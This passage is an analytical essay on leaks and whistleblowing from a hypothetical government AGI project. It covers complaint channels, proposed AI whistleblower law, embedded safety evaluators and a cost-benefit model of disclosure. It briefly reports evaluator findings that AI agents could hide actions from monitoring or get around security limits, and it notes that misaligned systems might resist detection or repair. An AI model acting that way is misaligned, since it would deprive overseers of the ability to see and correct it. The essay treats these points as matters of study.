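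The procedure might not cover an AGI project, because it applies to intelligence activities and Harris and Harris expect the Department of Energy to oversee a national project. An engineer at a national laboratory could complain to the department's own inspector general, but the same path and deadlines for reaching the intelligence committees wouldn't automatically apply. If Congress created an AGI project, it could fix this with one sentence declaring that any serious safety failure there counts as an urgent concern.

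The 1998 act also didn't protect the people who used it from reprisals. Delmas found in 2015 that intelligence employees had little protection and contractors had none. Congress extended protection to contractors in 2018. Enforcement still runs mainly through the inspectors general, so protection depends on the same officials who handle the complaint.

Thomas Drake's case shows what can happen to someone who tries lawful channels first. As Delmas recounts, Drake complained about the NSA's surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and both intelligence committees. Years later he gave a reporter information that he said was unclassified. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped those charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Delmas thinks Snowden could reasonably take the experience of Drake and three other NSA whistleblowers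 as evidence that complaining internally would be useless.

Lawful routes can sometimes make information public as well. Employees who think officials have wrongly classified a document may challenge the decision, and an interagency panel hears appeals. Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2012 the panel fully overturned the agency's decision in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned it in another 41%. That is a surprisingly good record for a body inside the executive branch, but appeals can take too long to help with a model that is about to be deployed.

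### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, that President Trump was using his office to get Ukraine to interfere in the 2020 election. The complaint centred on a phone call in which Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden.

Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August, the 14-day deadline. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead of forwarding it within seven days. The department's lawyers concluded that he didn't have to forward it, because the president was not a member of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Dozens of inspectors general later objected that this reasoning would discourage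 people from coming forward.

Atkinson couldn't send Congress the complaint himself. On 9 September he told the intelligence committees that it existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee's chairman issued a subpoena, and on 18 September the Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that the complaint concerned Trump's dealings with a foreign leader. The government gave the committees the complaint on 25 September, the day after the Speaker of the House announced an impeachment inquiry.

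So the complaint reached the committees after 44 days, although the law allowed only 21. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later.

The case is often cited as a success for the lawful route, and it was one in the important sense that Congress got the document without the officer having to give it to a newspaper. But that took a stubborn inspector general, a House controlled by the opposition party and other people's leaks. The Justice Department's reasoning could easily apply to an AGI project if, for example, the president personally ordered engineers to skip a safety test. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which should make that obstacle less likely to recur.

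### The complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an intelligence employee had filed a complaint in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, and that Congress still hadn't seen it. The complaint was so highly classified that officials kept it in a safe while they argued about how to share it. It alleged that the director's office had restricted the distribution of an intelligence report for political reasons, and that a lawyer there had failed to report a possible crime.

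The inspector general's office had found the allegation about Gabbard not credible and couldn't reach a conclusion on the other one, so the seven-day deadline didn't apply. The employee could still go to the committees directly, but needed security instructions from Gabbard, the director and the subject of the complaint. The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of obstruction. Her office called the complaint baseless, and Gabbard said nobody had told her until December that she needed to give instructions. A few senior members of Congress read a heavily redacted version of the complaint in early February, more than eight months after the employee filed it.

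The complaint may well have been weak, and filtering out weak complaints is one purpose of the procedure. But a strong complaint about the director could get stuck in the same place. The law could avoid this by having someone other than the accused, such as the committees' own security staff, issue the security instructions. Since 2019, Congress has tried to make it easier for employees to proceed when they don't get adequate instructions, but an employee with extremely sensitive material still takes a risk by guessing what counts as secure.

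### How long an insider should wait

Requiring insiders to try lawful channels first is sensible when there is time. A complaint carries little risk compared with a leak, gives the director a chance to explain, and creates a record that makes any later disclosure more believable. It also lets people with more information catch an honest mistake.

The greatest problem is that complaints move too slowly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, the 21 days the law allows for a complaint would amount to three years of progress, and the 44 days the Ukraine complaint took would amount to more than six. Progress may never be nearly that fast, but an AGI project would still need shorter deadlines than these, which Congress set in 1998, when few intelligence scandals became irreversible within a month.

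The exception for useless channels also needs limits, because the leaker decides whether it applies. Someone who badly wants to leak will find reasons to distrust the inspector general. A missed legal deadline is better evidence than a general suspicion. If an inspector general has found a complaint credible and the committees still haven't received it a week after the deadline, an outsider can see that the procedure has failed. An insider who suspects a coup can't wait for that evidence, because filing a complaint might be dangerous, and has to rely on judgement.

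Even a complaint that arrives promptly may not lead to action. *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz's review in the CIA's journal, summarizes Sagar's view that Congress relies on the executive for information, so it can't actively regulate secret programmes, but it investigates well once somebody has revealed a problem. A good reporting channel addresses that reliance by giving Congress a source inside the project that the director doesn't control.

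### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed American law, would protect AI workers who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the most important protection these workers had at the time, a California statute, covered only reports of lawbreaking, although an AI system can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law.

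The bill would bar employers from retaliating against workers who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of weak security that could let foreign countries or criminals steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Employers couldn't use contracts to make workers waive these protections, as OpenAI's exit agreements seemed to do before a public controversy in 2024.

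The bill would protect only workers who report inside the company or to appropriate government officials, not those who go to the press or a watchdog group. Bullock and Arnold think it probably wouldn't cover highly speculative fears. This makes sense for trade secrets, but an engineer who believes a model might be hiding its goals could find it hard to show that the danger is specific enough.

Transformer reported in late 2025 that Congress seemed unlikely to pass new federal protections soon, and the bill doesn't appear to have become law since. In September 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which includes some protection for employees of frontier AI companies.

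The federal bill has no special provision for classified work. It might help an engineer at a private lab working for a state project if the lab fired them after they reported a danger to a cleared official. It wouldn't permit the engineer to show classified test results to an official who lacks clearance.

A project could also punish someone by taking away their clearance, which would end their work there as dismissal would. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. A law for a classified AGI project would have to say who could review such decisions, because otherwise the protection against dismissal might be of very little use.

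### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Insiders would have less need to report problems if independent reviewers were already inside to find them. AI companies began trying this in 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in which the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. The nonprofits made the pilot public on 22 October.

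The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. In three weeks they found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another might have let coding agents get around security limits. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

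OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the nonprofits couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is larger. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, from 16 October, collects security specialists' reactions to news that METR researchers would have the same access as employees. One specialist welcomed the step but said that six people couldn't audit a frontier lab, because they would inevitably miss things while reading a large company's internal reports and designing their own tests.

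Employee-level access still has limits. For example, Anthropic staff may not tell METR about model architectures, and Anthropic controls some of what METR can publish. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk, so readers had to trust METR on part of the evidence.

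Payment is another weak point. Anthropic has named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the industry hasn't settled who should pay evaluators, how much access they should have, or whom they should report to. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made its staff less willing to do so.

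### Could a state project copy this?

A state project could copy the basic arrangement by giving evaluators security clearances and having them work in the same sealed rooms as the staff. This would protect technical secrets at least as well as OpenAI's rules did. A few dozen cleared evaluators would add some risk of a leak, but a worried engineer could lawfully raise a concern with someone on site who understood the evidence. At present, that engineer might have to explain a hidden loyalty in a neural network to an inspector general who has never investigated one.

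Publishing would be harder. An evaluator who broke an agreement with OpenAI could lose access and face a lawsuit, but one who published a state project's secrets could go to prison. A director who could also decide what was classified could keep any unwelcome finding from the public. It would be better to send the full, unredacted report to the congressional committees at the same time as the director, and to let the evaluators publish an unclassified verdict.

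The Department of Energy already works with a body of this kind. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites. The board keeps representatives at the most important sites and issues public recommendations, even though much of the work there is secret. It can't order a site to stop work, but the energy secretary has to say publicly whether the department accepts its recommendations. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right to information. An AGI project would change faster than a plutonium plant, so its evaluators would need to be able to report within days.

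The government can easily silence evaluators it can dismiss. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the NSA's phone records programme. This left the board with too few members to conduct much of its official business. Congress could try to stop a president from removing an AGI project's evaluators, though the courts might not uphold the restriction. Congress could at least require the government to tell the intelligence committees within a day of removing an evaluator, and guarantee the evaluator a private hearing with the committees.

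## Estimating whether a disclosure does more good than harm

Two short formulas put a leak's expected good and expected harm on the same scale:

$$\text{Benefit} = q \times t \times a \times (1-r) \times B$$

$$\text{Cost} = s \times (1-d) \times L + R + K$$

On the benefit side, q is the chance that the allegation is true, t is the chance that the leak comes in time, and a is the chance that somebody then corrects the problem. Lawful channels would have corrected it anyway with probability r, so only the remaining 1 − r counts toward the leak's benefit. B is the loss that the correction prevents.

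In the estimate of harm, s is the chance that useful technical content escapes, d is the chance that the recipients would have had it anyway, and L is the loss if they wouldn't have. R is the harm from rivals' reactions, and K is the harm from tighter secrecy afterwards.

B and L are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a reckless deployment has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm, B is 100. Any unit works as long as both formulas use the same one. The inputs and results in the worked cases are illustrative.

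### A governance leak

Suppose an engineer leaks a memo in which the director of an AGI project overrules a safety warning. Let B and L both be 100, with q = 0.8, t = 0.5, a = 0.3, r = 0.2, s = 0.05, d = 0.5, R = 2 and K = 1. The benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 100, or 9.6. The cost is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 + 2 + 1, or 5.5. The leak does more good than harm, by 4.1.

The four probabilities multiply to 9.6%, so the leak will still probably fail to correct anything that would not have been corrected without it. It harms the project and the public either way.

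The next table shows how far each input can move, with the others fixed, before the leak becomes harmful.

| Input | Illustrative value | The leak turns harmful if it is |
|---|---|---|
| q, allegation true | 0.8 | below 0.46 |
| t, in time | 0.5 | below 0.29 |
| a, somebody corrects the problem | 0.3 | below 0.17 |
| r, lawful channels would have worked | 0.2 | above 0.54 |
| B, loss averted | 100 | below 57 |
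| s, technical content escapes | 0.05 | above 0.13 |
| d, recipients would have had it anyway | 0.5 | no value does this |
| L, loss from technical content | 100 | above 264 |
| R, rivals' reactions | 2 | above 6.1 |
| K, tighter secrecy | 1 | above 5.1 |

The probabilities with the narrowest margins are s, which can rise by only about eight percentage points, and a, which can fall by about thirteen. The value of d hardly matters for a well-edited memo, because so little technical content is likely to escape.

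The threshold for r is lower than it may look. If lawful channels had only a 60% chance of working, the leak would still do more harm than good, because it causes harm whether or not it was needed.

### When technical content escapes

If the engineer sends the whole folder, including the training methods, s is 1. The harm rises to 53, and the leak causes a net loss of about 43. Such a leak would break even only if the four probabilities on the benefit side multiplied to at least 53%, which means exposure would have to be more likely than not to work. Few of the historical leaks would have met that standard in advance.

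These results depend heavily on how L compares with B. If L is ten times B, or 1,000, even the edited memo does more harm than good, with an expected harm of 28 and a net loss of 18.4. It would break even only if the engineer cut the chance of technical details escaping to about 1.3%. L could be this large relative to B if a memo about illegal spying on a few politicians also mentioned a method for designing pathogens.

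In the opposite case, L is a tenth of B. Even if the technical information is certain to escape, the harm is only 8, and the leak does slightly more good than harm. An example might be a document that exposes a coup but also contains a training detail that would save a rival two weeks.

Even the sign of L is uncertain for some secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that spreading a technique for medical reasoning has very different consequences from spreading one that makes weapons easier to build. They say it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when a broad improvement in AI spreads. An insider who thinks wide access to AI is good on balance would therefore put L near zero for many algorithmic insights, and might be much too relaxed about a technical leak.

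### Inputs that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each is conditional on the earlier ones. This is easy to get wrong with a and r, because officials who ignore a lawful complaint may also ignore a newspaper report.

Suppose officials are equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive. Responsive officials would correct the problem after a leak 55% of the time, and lawful channels would have worked 40% of the time. Unresponsive officials would correct it after a leak 5% of the time, and lawful channels would never have worked. The averages are still a = 0.3 and r = 0.2, but a × (1 − r) now averages 0.19 instead of 0.24, so the benefit falls from 9.6 to 7.6. Much of a leak's apparent value can come from cases where a complaint would have been enough.

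The formulas also give a false allegation no benefit, but they leave out the harm it could do by stopping a sound project or ruining an innocent director. Including that harm would usually be a small correction for a believable memo, but for a rumour it could be the largest term. If officials acted on 15% of false allegations and each mistake did 30 units of harm, the correction for a memo with a one-in-five chance of being false would be only 0.9 units.

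If the engineer tries a lawful channel first, they have to leak only if the complaint fails. On the illustrative numbers, that happens 84% of the time, so the expected harm from leaking falls from 5.5 to 4.6. The net gain rises to about 5.0 if the delay does no harm, but this advantage disappears if waiting cuts the chance of being in time from 50% to about 45%.

### Catastrophe on both sides

Someone who multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss on one side, and counts only ordinary harms on the other, can justify leaking either nothing or everything. A common argument against any leak from an AGI project is that it might, however improbably, help someone kill millions of people, and that exposing a scandal could never be worth this. The same reasoning supports leaking everything, because secrecy might let a few people deploy an AI system that kills everyone.

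When a leak could avert one catastrophe but cause another, making both larger by the same factor doesn't change whether it does more good than harm. If every loss in the governance example, including R and K, were a million times larger, the benefit would still exceed the harm by the same ratio, 9.6 to 5.5. The comparison depends on how much the leak lowers the chance of one catastrophe and raises the chance of the other.

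A precautionary rule of avoiding the choice with the worst possible outcome also doesn't help decide between leaking and silence when both could end in disaster.

Learning that AGI is more dangerous than people thought would raise both B and L, so it doesn't settle the question either. B would rise because reckless decisions about the system would be worse, and L would rise because a rival that obtained the system could make the same mistakes with less experience. The news would favour a leak only if it raised B more than L, as it might for a memo about an ignored warning, which gives rivals little to build with.

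Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project essay gives a reason to take the risk from secrecy seriously. He compares an AGI project with SpaceX's Starship rocket. The rocket's engineers have detailed simulations based on well-understood physics, yet their test launches have kept blowing up, and each time they fix the fault and try again. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a system's goals. Some failures would also make the system try to stop people from noticing or repairing them, so the project might not get a second attempt.

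The comparison supports a large B for some decisions, but a big B still has to pass through q, t and a.

### Why insiders misjudge

An insider who used these formulas would have to estimate the quantities they are least able to know. An engineer can often judge whether a memo is genuine, but usually doesn't know what foreign spies already have, how a rival's leaders would react, or which harmless-looking line would give someone else the information they were missing.

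Small errors that each look reasonable can add up when they are all in the same direction. Suppose the engineer uses the numbers in the governance example, but the true values of q, t, a and 1 − r are each ten percentage points lower. The true benefit is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 100, or 3.9, so a leak that seemed to have a net benefit of 4.1 has a net harm of 1.6.

An insider's errors are likely to push the estimate in the same direction. Someone angry with the director will tend to find the allegation more credible, the inspector general less trustworthy and the technical details less dangerous. Even if insiders' errors were random, the person who leaks would likely be one who overestimated the benefit, because of the unilateralist's curse.

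The director's estimates deserve no more trust. Kokotajlo suggests that the people in charge will be motivated to think they haven't taken huge risks and that the safety methods they approved are sound. A director with that motive would put q too low and R too high. Someone who had no stake in the answer and could see both the test results and the intelligence on rivals could make better estimates than either of them. A classified project may have nobody like that unless the legislature appoints someone.

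### From one leak to a policy

Even if a particular leak did good, that doesn't necessarily mean the government should tolerate leaks like it. On the illustrative numbers, one technical leak cancels the gains from between ten and eleven careful governance leaks. A lenient policy that encouraged ten more careful leaks and one more technical one would therefore do slightly more harm than good, even though most of the added leaks would be worthwhile.

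A policy on leaks also affects leaders who never suffer one, and deterring their misconduct could matter more than the leaks themselves. If fear of exposure made misconduct that would do 100 units of harm five percentage points less likely, it would prevent 5 units of expected harm, which is more than the net gain from leaking the memo.

American officials call this kind of restraint the Front-Page Rule. *A Partial Defense of the Front-Page Rule* (Goldsmith, 2014) quotes the version endorsed by a group that President Obama appointed to review surveillance after Snowden's leaks. Under that version, the government shouldn't undertake a secret activity if it couldn't persuade Americans that the activity was wise and necessary once they learned of it. A corollary, which Just Security also quotes, is that if another government's anger would probably outweigh the value of the intelligence, officials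 should not collect it.

Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, defended the rule only for surveillance that takes place in the United States or affects Americans. He proposed that agencies plan in detail how they would answer the public if any such activity leaked. An AGI project could do the same for its main safety decisions. If a director couldn't write a convincing explanation for overruling a warning, they would find out while there was still time to reconsider.

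It is unclear how closely officials follow the rule. The review group wanted them to reinstate it, which suggests it had lapsed. Walter Pincus, a veteran national security reporter quoted by the Hoover Institution, said many intelligence officials find it a "bizarre question" whether Americans would approve of a secret operation.

The evidence of restraint is better in banking. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied its customer files and sold the German ones to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The leak became public on 14 February 2008, when police raided the home of a prominent executive. Johannesen and Stolper (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, compared foreign-owned deposits in tax havens with those in other banking centres. The two had moved together before the leak, but in the first quarter of 2008 deposits in the havens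 fell by more than 10% relative to deposits in the other centres.

They also looked at 46 listed Swiss banks that were later found to have helped, or admitted helping, Americans evade tax. Over four days these banks' shares returned 2.2% less than normal. The shortfall was 6.1% for banks that US prosecutors went on to investigate and 1.2% for those that came forward voluntarily. Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion had no abnormal losses, so the financial crisis is unlikely to explain the whole effect. None of the 46 banks had lost any files, so the leak changed behaviour and expectations well beyond those it exposed.

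Twelve later events, including the Panama Papers, had much smaller effects or none that the study could clearly detect. Johannesen and Stolper think tax evaders and bankers learned from the first leak that leaks could happen, and learned little more from later ones. The leaders of an AGI project already know about Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden, so one more leak might do little to restrain them, although a visible change in the law or in the project's security could still alter how likely they think exposure is.

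### Fewer records

Fear of exposure can make leaders behave better, but it can also make them leave less evidence. In 2002 CIA officers at a secret prison in Thailand began filming the interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda suspect, partly to protect themselves against accusations if he died. That October, according to ProPublica, headquarters told them to reuse the same tape every day, which erased the previous day's recording. Headquarters said the tapes would endanger Americans if outsiders obtained them.

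Ninety-two tapes survived, and some showed waterboarding. Senior officials, including two successive White House counsels, opposed destroying them. On 2 November 2005 the Washington Post published a report on the secret prisons, and within days Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's undercover operations, ordered the tapes destroyed on his own authority. An internal email that the ACLU published quotes him as saying "the heat from destroying is nothing" compared with the tapes becoming public.

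The Post's story helped persuade Rodriguez to stop waiting for permission to destroy the tapes, which he had wanted gone since 2002. He was also under pressure from senators, who were proposing a commission on the treatment of prisoners, and from a federal judge, who was asking about interrogation recordings. Prosecutors investigated but charged neither him nor his chief of staff.

If an AGI project's leaders reacted like this, later leaks would be less convincing. Halving *a* from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the benefit of the governance leak to 4.8, which is less than its harm. A lenient policy could therefore make otherwise beneficial leaks do more harm than good, simply because directors would telephone instead of writing. Missing records would also hinder inspectors and the project's own safety staff, who need to know why earlier tests failed.

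The CIA case suggests a partial remedy. Before Rodriguez destroyed the tapes, the agency's inspector general had insisted that his investigators see them, and his office kept thousands of pages of documents. If an AGI project automatically sent records of its test results and safety decisions to an independent office, its director couldn't erase them after bad press, but could still avoid creating the most embarrassing records.

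Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee dissented less once they knew the Fed would publish transcripts of their meetings, but they also seem to have prepared better. They didn't know the transcripts existed until October 1993. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about before and after the change.

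Meetings became more scripted and less interactive. To separate the effect of publication from changes in the economy, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare in advance, the newer ones used more numbers and covered more topics. In the less scripted debate about what to do, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and dissented less.

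The newer members also gained influence over which topics their colleagues raised, which suggests that they brought better information. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. The Fed is therefore weaker evidence against exposure than the drop in dissent alone would suggest. But the Fed's members knew their words would be published in full after five years. A director who fears that a single memo will leak next week without its context has more reason to write nothing down.

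### Which inputs have evidence

Most of the inputs are guesses, so the estimated benefit can vary widely. Suppose an observer thinks q could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, t from 0.2 to 0.8, a from 0.1 to 0.6, and 1 − r from 0.5 to 0.95. With B at 100, the benefit could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 41. Claiming that a proposed leak has an expected net benefit of 4.1 would be false precision.

The nearest official figures for q come from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The office receives disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees and can refer them to the head of the agency concerned for investigation. In the four years to 2025, agency reports substantiated at least part of 153 disclosures and didn't substantiate 80, a substantiation rate of about 66%. With q at 0.66, the governance leak would still do more good than harm, with a benefit of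 7.9.

But the Office received 6,457 new disclosures in those years and referred only 97, or about 1.5%, so the 66% describes cases that had passed a strict filter. The agencies also investigated themselves, which could make the rate too low. A disclosure that the Office doesn't refer isn't necessarily false, so we don't know what share of all disclosures were true. And most involved ordinary government work, such as mine inspections and broken fire sprinklers, which outsiders can check far more easily than the goals of an AI system.

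The evidence on r shows why lawful channels might fail but not how often. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) counts seven "urgent concern" submissions among 318 complaints between October 2025 and March 2026. The office has a legal right to direct access to information but lacks technical access to most records outside the director of national intelligence's own organization. So it often has to request records from units whose leaders may be the people under scrutiny, which it says creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction".

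The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard shows how hard it can be to measure either q or r afterwards. It involved an intercepted call between two foreigners about someone close to President Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. Analysts couldn't tell whether the callers were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information. The Republican chairmen of the two intelligence committees agreed that the complaint wasn't credible, while the senior Senate Democrat said the version he saw was too heavily redacted to judge. Whistleblower Aid (2026), representing the employee, dates the first filing to mid-April 2025, which would make the wait nearly ten months. The inspector general blamed the delay partly on a 43-day government shutdown. Whether the channel failed or worked correctly but slowly depends on whether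 the allegation was true.

Historical dates can be used to estimate t, but only for programmes that changed slowly. For a, history provides individual cases but no reliable rate, and some apparent corrections didn't correct anything. ProPublica reports that a journalist's questions in late 2002 led the CIA to close its prison in Thailand. The agency moved the two prisoners to another secret prison in Poland, where an officer threatened one of them with a gun and a power drill. A leak that closed one AGI facility could likewise just move the work elsewhere.

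Of the terms for harm, d has the best evidence, which is the measured gap between downloadable and closed models, though a classified project might be much further ahead. Estimates of R rely on a few historical comparisons and on guesses about foreign leaders. For K, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protections, such as isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication, to reduce productivity, and to reduce it more when protecting insights than when protecting weights. They don't estimate the size of the loss.

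B and L are the most speculative. Kokotajlo gives percentages for different ways an AGI might turn out misaligned, but he calls them forced guesses, and they add up to only 95%.

Nobody seems to have counted how often a document that a careful editor considered harmless later helped a rival, so there is no good figure for s. A rival that benefited would have good reason to keep quiet. In the governance example, whether the leak does more good than harm depends on whether the chance of technical escape is 5% or 15%, and an insider probably couldn't tell those two apart.
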